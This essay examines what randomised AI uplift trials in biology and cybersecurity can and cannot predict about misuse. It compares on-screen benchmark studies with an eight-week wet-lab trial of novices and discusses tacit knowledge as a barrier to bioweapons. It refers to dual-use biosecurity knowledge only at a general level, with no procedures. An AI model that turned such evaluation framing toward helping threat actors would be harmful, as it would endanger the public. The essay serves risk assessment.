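# From AI Uplift Trials to Real-World Misuse: What the Results Can and Cannot Predict

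## What an uplift trial measures and what is inferred from it

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers recruit participants, randomly choose which of them may use the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed this method in the 1920s and 1930s to compare crop yields, and medical researchers adopted it in the 1940s. In trials about AI misuse, the task represents part of a harmful project, such as planning laboratory work or breaking into a computer network. AI developers and governments use the results to judge how much the model would help someone who intended to carry out the project.

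The field is small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025, and discussed 16 studies with them. Six of the studies were about biology, the most common subject, and seven tried in some way to estimate how much a model could help an attacker in the worst case. Participant numbers ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers on three of the studies expected to publish nothing from them, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy.

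### Uplift and random assignment

Uplift is the difference between what a person can achieve with an AI model and what the same person could achieve without it. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), the standard textbook on the subject, defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to those same people, at the same time, without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. Testing each person twice does not solve this, because by the second attempt the person has learned something from the first.

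So researchers compare two groups of people instead. The AI group gets the model, and the comparison group gets only other resources, usually the internet. This works if the two groups would have done equally well under equal conditions. There is no reason to expect that if people choose their own group, because the keen and the technically able will tend to choose the AI. With random assignment, participants still differ in skill, patience and prior knowledge, but those differences don't affect who gets the model.

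This holds on average over many imagined repetitions of the trial. In a single trial with 20 people per group, chance can easily put most of the able participants in one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly et al., 2026) therefore advises researchers to measure participants' expertise and AI experience beforehand and, in trials of fewer than 500 people, to randomise separately within each level of both.

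If all this goes well, the researchers can conclude that access to the model caused the difference in results among these participants, on this task, in this period. The comparison between groups measures the effect of access rather than use, because access was assigned at random and some people in the AI group may hardly have opened the model. Estimating the effect on those who actually used it takes further assumptions.

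Random assignment is also easy to confuse with random sampling, which pollsters use to pick respondents who represent a country. In a trial, random assignment determines which volunteers get the treatment, but not who volunteers. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023), in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, explain that cancer trials take patients who come to the clinic and meet the entry rules. Such a trial supports a fair comparison between treatments within that group, but doctors need a further assumption to apply the comparison to patients in general. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, write that without other assumptions, a perfectly randomised experiment shows only "that something caused something, not what causes what."

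### A small invented example

In a hypothetical trial, 200 novices with no training in biology each have a day to write a plan for a routine, harmless laboratory procedure. They are randomly assigned to an AI group or a comparison group, with 100 in each. Experts mark each plan as a pass or a fail without knowing which group it came from. In the comparison group 10 people pass, a baseline success rate of 10%, and in the AI group 20 pass.

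There are two common ways to report uplift. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, and the risk difference is the first rate minus the second. If 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 10 percentage points. The two figures can give very different impressions. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be a single point. Rates of 70% and 60% also differ by 10 points, but their ratio is only about 1.17. Attackers may have a different baseline from the people in the trial, and it is an open question which figure carries over better to them.

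The measured difference is also subject to chance. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 0.2 to 19.8 points. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 12 points below zero to 32 above. Even the larger trial's result is fairly weak evidence, although many fields would call it "significant". Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this big if the model made no difference, is just under 0.05. Msaouel and colleagues translate p-values into coin tosses, and 0.05 is about as surprising as four tails in a row. Kelly and colleagues would ask for a p-value below 0.005 before anyone makes a new causal claim about AI.

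*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which ran volunteers through a trial protocol, concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers do not face a single go/no-go decision, so a study should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. This argument has some merit, since a pass rate alone does not show why people passed. But a description of changed behaviour cannot replace an estimate of the size of the change when the question is how much more dangerous a model makes someone, and a developer who reports "little uplift" is making a claim about size.

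### Four kinds of validity

Shadish and colleagues group the ways an experiment's conclusion can be wrong into four categories, and most writing on uplift trials uses their categories.

*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data show a difference and how precisely they measure its size. The trial with 20 people per group lacks this kind of validity.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the treatment caused the difference between the groups. It is weaker if members of the comparison group secretly use a chatbot at home, or if those who get discouraged drop out.

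*Construct validity* is the extent to which a study's treatments and measures match the researchers' descriptions of them. Passing a written exercise may not demonstrate "laboratory competence", and if the AI group also got a training session, the treatment was more than "access to AI".

*External validity* concerns whether the same causal relationship would hold for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes.

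Esterling and colleagues show how much a trial's result can differ from what is inferred from it, using a fictional research group that wants more people to turn up for jury service. The group posts ordinary reminders to half of those summoned in Riverside County, California, and warnings of fines or prison to the other half. The warnings raise turnout by 10%. The group announces that enforcement messages cause juror turnout, then repeats the identical experiment in neighbouring Orange County, which is richer, and finds no effect. The randomisation is flawless both times. Even the Riverside result is open to doubt. The warning card had a longer text than the reminder, and the length may have raised turnout, or the court clerk may have counted valid excuses as attendance.

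A good score under one heading does not make up for a bad one under another. For example, a well-randomised trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what Kelly and colleagues call "a credible answer to the wrong question."

### What uplift is not

Kelly and colleagues compared how leading organisations use the word "uplift" and found contradictory definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and gives no definition of the method. OpenAI seldom uses it, and then for a change in performance between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Findings of "no significant uplift" in two safety reports could therefore refer to different quantities.

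Uplift is defined as a change, so it can be zero or negative. A model that gives confident wrong advice, for example, can leave people worse off than a search engine would. Kelly and colleagues avoid the term "uplift" where they can because it presupposes that people do better with AI, which not every trial finds. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer for the same reason.

Benchmarks and red-teaming do not measure uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions put to the model, with no human participants, and Paskov and colleagues note that benchmarks alone predict real-world effects poorly. To benefit from a model, a person has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it, and the comparison group may find the same answer with a search engine. A model could therefore score 90% on a biology exam and give its users almost no uplift. Red-teaming involves people, who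 try to provoke a model into harmful output, but it provides examples of the worst the model can produce, not an estimate of what users gain.

Uplift also differs from the performance of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself with software tools. If an agent breaks into a test network without its operator's involvement, the result is evidence about the agent. Assessing uplift also requires asking what the operator could have done without it. Kelly and colleagues object that many capability thresholds, the levels of ability that developers treat as calling for stronger safeguards, are ambiguous on this point. These thresholds mention both increasing human capabilities and automating expert work, but do not specify whether the human standard is a person with AI or without it.

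Finally, uplift is only one factor in the total risk of an attack, which also depends on how many people try, how likely they were to succeed without the model and how much harm a success would do. If there are ten attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a model that doubles that chance raises the expected number of successes from 0.01 a year to 0.02. With a thousand attempts a year, the same doubling raises it from 1 to 2. A well-funded state laboratory that would succeed without help poses a large risk, but the model adds almost nothing to it.

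### From the trial to the threat

Kelly and colleagues offer a template for claiming no more than the evidence supports. For the invented trial, the claim would be roughly that, among novices with a day to write a laboratory plan, assignment to the model raised the pass rate by an estimated 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 19.8) compared with the internet alone, and that conclusions about other people or tasks need more evidence.

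No government commissions a trial to learn that. It wants to know what the model would do for a person or group that intends serious harm, a *threat actor*. To get there one needs an argument, and its premises are these:

1. The measured effect is real. The model caused it, and chance or a flaw in the trial did not.
2. The tasks stand for the harmful work.
3. The participants resemble threat actors in the ways that matter to the size of the effect.
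4. The AI access and the comparison condition resemble what threat actors would have, with the model and without it.
5. The steps that the trial left out do not change the answer.

*Conclusion:* the model would change a threat actor's prospects by about as much as it changed the participants' results.

Random assignment supports only the claim that the effect is real, and even this support is weaker than in medicine. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that patients in a drug trial who are not given the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere, while anyone in an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another tab.

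The other premises depend on knowledge from outside the trial about what a harmful project involves and who attempts one. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study worried that its practice networks might not be realistic enough, in which case "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Participants may also not resemble the people of concern, and this is harder to check than in most fields because nobody can recruit a sample of would-be bioterrorists. Another interviewee studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much, but a researcher with a larger budget could repeat the study with lawyers. Trials also leave out steps, because researchers have to pick one route through a harmful project to study. Finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

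The premise about AI access also depends on timing. The expert who raised the point about chatbots complained that people conflate how well users do with a model now and how well they would do some years after its release, when they have had practice. A trial measures current performance, but a decision to release a model often depends on later performance.

Esterling and colleagues argue that no kind of validity takes priority over the others, and that a general causal claim lacking any of them does not follow from the evidence. Likewise, none of these premises takes priority, and the conclusion does not follow if any of them is false. Depending on how a premise fails, the model may be more or less dangerous than the trial suggests.

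A trial understates the threat if, for instance, its participants have never used a chatbot, because an attacker can spend months learning to use one. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for such participants, since they do not know how to use the tool, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning.

A trial overstates the threat if the comparison group has fewer resources than an attacker would. Suppose the researchers in the invented example had barred the comparison group from the internet, and that 18 of the 100 would have passed with a search engine, rather than the 10 who did. The reported uplift would be 10 points, but the uplift for anyone with an ordinary internet connection would be 2.

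## Written tests and laboratory work

The assumption that a trial's tasks represent the harmful work is especially open to doubt in biology. Producing a pathogen takes weeks of handling living material, but participants in most public trials have only written plans or looked up information. Their results are relevant to the threat only if people who do better on these tasks also do better in a *wet lab*, a laboratory for handling biological material.

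Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices, using much the same models, mostly from the first half of 2025. In one, participants answered questions and wrote code, and those with AI did several times as well as those without. In the other, participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without.

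### A large gain on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight biology benchmarks. (*In silico* means "on a computer", and dual-use knowledge can serve both research and harm.) Ten novices, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, spent two months on six sets of written questions. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program in Python, and each typically did one long coding task. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those working with AI could use several models side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

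Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. At 5% the odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the reported figure. So accuracy with AI was nearer 3.5 times accuracy without it (the risk ratio), or about 12 percentage points higher (the risk difference).

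The baseline is low partly because the scoring is strict. On three of the tests, each question lists several statements about a laboratory problem, and a participant has to pick every true one and no false ones. Random guessing on five statements would succeed about 3% of the time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting failed experiments, novices without AI scored 5.1%, not far above guessing, and novices with AI scored 27.7%. When the baseline is that low, almost any real improvement produces a large ratio. Participants with AI also did better on a measure that gives partial credit, so the strict scoring did not create the gain.

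Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI scored higher than they did on three. The experts scored 22.2% on the virology test, and on a similar test about human pathogens they scored 31.0% against the novices' 41.3%. The experts scored higher on a test of basic molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time.

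The assisted novices often did worse than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, the novices scored 42.2% and the best model 60.5%. Newer models have widened the gap. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models on the virology test, about twice what the novices scored using models from mid-2025. The clearest exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. That exception is doubtful, however, because some participants found questions from the test online and Zhang and colleagues ended its data collection early.

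So a benchmark score can overstate what a novice gets out of a model, even when both answer the same written questions and no laboratory work is involved.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a 13-hour virology exercise. Participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone a published paper at the start that contained the key method, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the gain on the other benchmarks may have come from finding information faster, and might shrink for anyone who has the right source or enough time to look for it. However, this is only one exercise with about 15 participants, and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions.

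The study also has some weaknesses as an experiment. Zhang and colleagues did not randomise the written tests. Each of the ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability could not favour either condition. But six of the eight benchmarks depend on the same ten people. Participants could also stop when they felt they were making no progress, and those working without AI may have given up early because they knew a chatbot would have helped. These problems could have inflated the gain somewhat, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the fivefold difference on the virology test.

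Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI models may be lowering a historical barrier to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and *tacit knowledge*. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. The results support the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge. No participant handled any biological material, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results transfer to wet labs.

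### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far to address it. The researchers ran the trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants were 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group and 76 to a comparison group that had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

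The participants attempted five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They began with pipetting, which means accurately measuring very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a harmless virus. The last was to measure a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues chose safe materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous.

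Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out which equipment to use and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. This imitates a novice working alone much more closely than a multiple-choice question does, but the laboratory was already fully equipped and stocked.

Hong and colleagues also tried to prevent bias in the marking. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, and two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected them and mixed the two groups' samples together. The assessors then applied numerical criteria without knowing who had used AI. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance as success in all three core tasks, because failing any one would stop a person from making a virus.

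Four people in the AI group and five in the comparison group succeeded. The table shows this result and the results for individual tasks, combining success rates from Active Site's published summary with risk ratios from Hong and colleagues.

| Outcome | AI group | Comparison group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
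| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Cell culture came closest to a significant result, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the comparison group succeeded at cell culture, and the p-value fell to 0.025. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because leaving out people who dropped out loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one low p-value is not very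 surprising.

### What nine successes can show

The trial found no significant difference, but with only nine successes among 153 people, it could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have come out ahead.

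The AI group also needed a large advantage for the result to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided version of Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts and tests only for an advantage to the AI group. Given five successes in the comparison group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach a p-value below 0.05, a success rate of 17% and more than two and a half times the comparison group's. With 12 successes, the p-value would have been about 0.06, and the main result would still have been "no significant difference".

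A trial's *power* is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough for a gap of that size. The tasks turned out to be much harder. At the comparison group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

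Doubling the odds of success would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and roughly two out of three trials like this one would have missed an effect of that size. Tripling the odds would have raised the rate to about 17%, and about a quarter of such trials would have missed that. The trial is therefore good evidence against the jump to 40% that its designers planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

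The size of the uplift that a trial can miss matters more here than in most research. When a drug trial fails to show a benefit, doctors can keep using the old treatment, and patients lose little. But if an AI trial misses a doubling in performance and the developer concludes that there was no uplift, the developer may release the model with fewer safeguards than it needs.

### Partial progress

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues looked for ways to use the rest of the data. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks are related but not identical, and they allowed for differences in ability between participants. For the three core tasks together, the estimated risk ratio is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability,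 if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) For a typical similar task outside the trial, the estimated ratio is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

On this basis, Hong and colleagues describe the uplift as probably modest and put its upper limit at about 2.6. This estimate is more informative than the main result, but five tasks are very few from which to learn how much the effect varies between tasks, so the prediction for a new task depends a good deal on the statistical model's assumptions. The upper limit is also specific to these participants and AI models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

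They also broke down every task except pipetting into steps, such as starting the task, asking for materials and asking for the right ones. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far; the exception was completing molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17, evidently because it divides the tasks differently.) For each of the four tasks, Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

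The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reached the fourth step of a task had also reached the first three, so an early lead carries over into the later counts. The first step was only to report having started, and more of the AI group did so. That difference matters for some threat models, since a person who never starts poses no danger, but starting a task is far from being able to finish it.

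The AI group was also faster at cell culture. Half of its members had succeeded by about day 31, while the comparison group reached that point at about day 45. Participants who succeeded typically needed three attempts with AI and four without it. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in speed for the other core tasks. The separate tasks are hard to compare because participants chose what to work on and could not try virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture. Some of the AI group's lead in virus production may come from having more people who were allowed to attempt it.

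### Watching ten people work

A much smaller trial shows some of what the success rates leave out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. They had three days to get bacteria to make a particular protein, and could try again if they failed. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024, and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

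Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished, and a laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. A difference of one person is too small to indicate the size of the effect. Staff also advised anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done without that help.

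The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In an early version, volunteers talked to a model that could see and hear them. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The volunteers found the voice distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the equipment problem, but people then complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

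A benchmark would be unlikely to reveal problems caused by missing information or long answers. An exam question normally includes all the facts needed to answer it, and a correct answer loses no marks for being long. In a laboratory, the prompt may not specify which machine is on the bench, and a novice has to find the one relevant sentence in the answer while an experiment is under way.

The Los Alamos team decided that its task had been too easy, because people without AI could mostly do it, and recommended tasks that hardly anyone in a comparison group can complete. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that such hard tasks are poorly suited to measuring a small uplift. If nearly everyone fails without AI, a model that turned novices into competent technicians would be easy to detect, but one that only doubled their chances of success would be very hard to detect in a group of 77. The Los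 Alamos team also advised splitting the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier part, so that researchers can still measure something when few people finish.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the contrast between "four times as accurate" and "no significant difference" comes from how the two teams report their results. AI raised scores by about 12 percentage points on the screen-based tasks and success rates by 13.6 points in cell culture. The ratios of results with AI to results without it are much further apart (about 3.5 and 1.25), because novices without AI got only about 5% of the screen-based tasks right, while over half of the comparison group succeeded at cell culture. Looking only at percentage points, and only at cell culture, would suggest that AI helps about as much in a laboratory as on a test.

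The full sequence of core tasks doesn't fit that conclusion. Its baseline was about as low as the one on screen, yet AI's estimated effect was slightly negative, and the 95% interval extends only to a gain of 6.9 points. On the ratio scale, the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a risk ratio of about 2.4, just below the upper limit Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. The two sets of results are therefore barely compatible with AI helping as much in the laboratory as on screen. It is more likely that AI helps less in the laboratory, but how much less is very uncertain.

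The choice of AI models probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Safeguards don't explain the difference either. Hong and colleagues' models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards, which if anything should have made AI look less helpful in the on-screen tasks.

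That leaves four differences that could matter: the way success was measured, the time available, the people and the kind of work.

Hong and colleagues scored the same people in several ways, so their data show how the measure of success affects the result. AI's advantage was most consistent for single steps, less consistent for whole tasks and absent for all three core tasks together. Requiring success on all three evidently hides some of the help that people got. But scoring each task separately does not close the gap between laboratory work and written tests, because the estimated ratios for single tasks range from 0.85 to 1.58, well below the ratio for written tests.

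The effect of time is less clear. With 156 hours instead of a few, the comparison group may have had time to find by searching what the AI group got at once. The 13-hour virology exercise supports this idea, since AI did not help there once everyone had the right paper. Two other results suggest otherwise. Without AI, Zhang and colleagues' participants barely improved as they spent longer on a question, and in the laboratory the AI group still led in cell culture after eight weeks. Neither study varied the time limit, so neither can isolate the effect of time.

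The written tests and the laboratory work also had different participants. Those in the laboratory were mostly science and engineering students, who had received four hours of general training in using AI. Most test takers had no scientific background, but some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. The test takers may have been worse at biology and better at using a chatbot than the laboratory participants, and either difference could make AI more useful to them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on prior experience with biology or with AI, but a trial of this size could easily miss such an effect.

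The most important difference between the two studies for the premise is the kind of work, but comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Nobody took part in both, and everyone who did laboratory work also had more time, a different background and a harder standard of success. A trial could isolate it by having the same novices first answer written questions about a procedure and then carry it out, with or without AI. If AI improved their answers much more than their laboratory results, the gap would lie between knowing a procedure and being able to carry it out. If it improved both equally, something other than the kind of work would have to explain the gap between the published studies.

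No later wet-lab trial appears to have been published, although Active Site says it intends to repeat its own as models and users improve. The best evidence on laboratory work is therefore still about models from mid-2025. It gives good reason not to treat a gain on a written test as an estimate of the gain in a laboratory, but it does not show how large a correction to make.

It also does not show that a lack of hands-on skill was what held the novices back. In the laboratory, AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which requires careful handling and a trained eye. It did not help novices complete molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is choosing the right pieces of DNA, which a written test could cover. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and report that the models frequently gave incorrect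 advice.

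## Missing manual skill or wrong advice

In Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, describe two interpretations of that result. Some people took it as confirmation that biology depends on practical know-how that a chatbot can't pass on. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

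If the novices lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help them much, and the trial's result could hold for years. If they followed wrong advice, the result may already be out of date, because newer models may give better advice.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. In discussions of laboratory work, the term covers several abilities that novices acquire in different ways.

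*Manual skill* includes measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately and moving cells between containers without contaminating them. People learn it through repetition, which reading does not replace.

*Visual judgement* is the ability to look through a microscope and tell whether cells are healthy. Novices usually learn this from someone who points at examples, and a model that accepts photographs might provide some of that teaching.

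*Knowing what to ask* means noticing which detail of a failed experiment matters, describing it clearly and recognising a wrong answer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a harmless example. The reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. A chatbot could have explained the terms, but the reporter thought doing anything with them would take an exhausting amount of work. The article concludes that language models can solve specific problems "for people who know what to ask for."

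*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay published by SecureBio, instead uses categories from the academic literature. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know part of the job.

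AI seems most likely to help with the weak kind of tacit knowledge, because a model may have learned any trick that an expert has written down, even in an obscure forum. The trial provides no evidence about the communal kind, because every participant worked alone.

### The record of weapons programmes

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, 1995) is the classic study of tacit knowledge as a barrier. It draws on interviews with designers at American nuclear weapons laboratories, who said they had worked beside experienced colleagues for years before they could judge whether to trust a computer's prediction about a design.

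MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long different countries took to build a bomb. If written information were enough, later programmes should have been quicker than the first, which took about three years. Most were slower, including the Soviet programme, which had detailed intelligence about the American design, and the British one, which had scientists who had helped to develop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a generation passed without anyone designing nuclear weapons, the skill could die out and people would have to reinvent much of it.

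In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) makes a similar case for biology, partly from interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. A Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, needed years to mass-produce an agent that military scientists had already developed elsewhere, even though it received documents and experienced staff from their programme. She puts much of the blame for such delays on secrecy and rigid management, which kept specialists from sharing what they knew. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, another of her cases, had money and university-trained members, but its biological programme still failed.

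These histories are good evidence that instructions alone did not let the programmes copy one another, but weaker evidence about novices with a chatbot. The programmes were long and complicated, and shortages of material or bad management could have slowed them even if every scientist had been an expert. Much of the knowledge the programmes lacked was communal or took years of specialist work to acquire. Neither study measured how long a beginner needs to learn routine techniques.

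In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera applies the argument to ordinary laboratory work. Olvera writes that most of the relevant techniques have published instructions, but biologists learn to carry them out by failing repeatedly while someone more experienced supervises, much as plumbers and surgeons do. Even pipetting depends on the angle of the tip, the thickness of the liquid and the temperature of the room, and students sometimes try more than 50 times before it works. Some biological molecules are so fragile that a trembling hand can break them.

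### The case against the barrier

Jia and colleagues object that this treats easy and hard skills as one obstacle. They rank the skills by how long each takes to learn. Manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work take days with supervision and weeks without it. Running a whole procedure in the right order, or spotting a common failure such as contamination, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

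They think the skills that are slow to learn are a real barrier, but that the simplest route to misuse needs only the ones that are quick to learn. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that some 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that training material is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

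The figures on students show that basic skills are common, but most of these people had teachers, which is Olvera's point about apprenticeship. The number of graduates also can't show that basic skills are *enough* to do harm. Someone could accept everything in the essay about pipetting and still think that an attacker would eventually hit a failure that takes an expert to diagnose. A Hindustan Times article on AI and bioterrorism similarly describes the ability to work out why a delicate experiment has failed as essential and as something no textbook alone can teach.

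### How the novices managed by hand

The laboratory trial provides better evidence on self-taught novices than either the weapons histories or the number of biology graduates, because its participants had no teacher. They did well at the most manual tasks. About 80% met the standard for pipetting, typically after five attempts with AI and eight without. Half of the AI group met it within about two days, and half of the comparison group within about three. Many had probably held a pipette before, since participants reported more experience with pipetting than with any other technique. Measuring out dye is also easier than handling fragile molecules. Still, these results fit Jia and colleagues' estimate of weeks better than they fit a barrier that only apprenticeship can overcome.

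Cell culture is a more demanding test, and over half of the comparison group still passed it. Hong and colleagues write that this was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that the task would be difficult because of tacit knowledge. (The "anticipated" is odd, because their own sample-size calculation had assumed 53%.)

That calculation also includes a forecast, based on pilot work, of how many participants would succeed at each core task with AI and without it.

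| Core task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Observed without AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

The researchers expected AI to add 27 percentage points in molecular cloning and 5 in cell culture. AI actually helped more with cell culture, the more manual of the two. This is hard to explain if AI's main limitation was that it could not supply manual skill. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* includes help with tasks that involve tacit knowledge among the signs of a modest benefit.

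I wouldn't lean on three tasks too heavily, though.

The standard for cloning was especially strict and required two products with no errors. On a looser standard of one product with at most a few errors, 29% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 24% of the group without AI.

Hong and colleagues also found signs that the novices missed having someone to show them what to do. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This comparison slightly overstates YouTube's lead, because people who liked AI could split their votes among several models. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

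How people used the models varied widely, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Heavier users did not clearly do better at cell culture, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues did not run the same analysis for cloning because too few people succeeded at it.

### Recoding from the notebooks

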